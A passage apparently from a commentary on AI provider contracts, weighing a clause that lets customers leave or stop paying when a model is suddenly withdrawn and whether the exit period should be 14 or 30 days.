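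A competitor whose contract doesn't mention sudden withdrawal can probably still withdraw its models, without pausing any fees. A careful buyer would notice this, but sales staff will object that a withdrawal clause frightens buyers, especially if competitors leave it out. The clause costs the provider less than it seems to, because customers who pay by usage never pay for requests that a model didn't answer, so the cost comes from minimum commitments and prepaid fees. The first provider to adopt the clause would still have to explain it to buyers who had never thought about the problem.

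The length of the exit period is harder to settle. With a 14-day limit, a provider that expects to lose customers on day 15 has a reason to restore the model before it is safe. A 30-day limit reduces that pressure but leaves businesses waiting longer, and under it the nineteen-day shutdown in June would not have given anyone a right to leave. A company that can use the substitute loses little by accepting 30 days, because it isn't paying for the missing model, but one whose only product needs that particular model should insist on 14.
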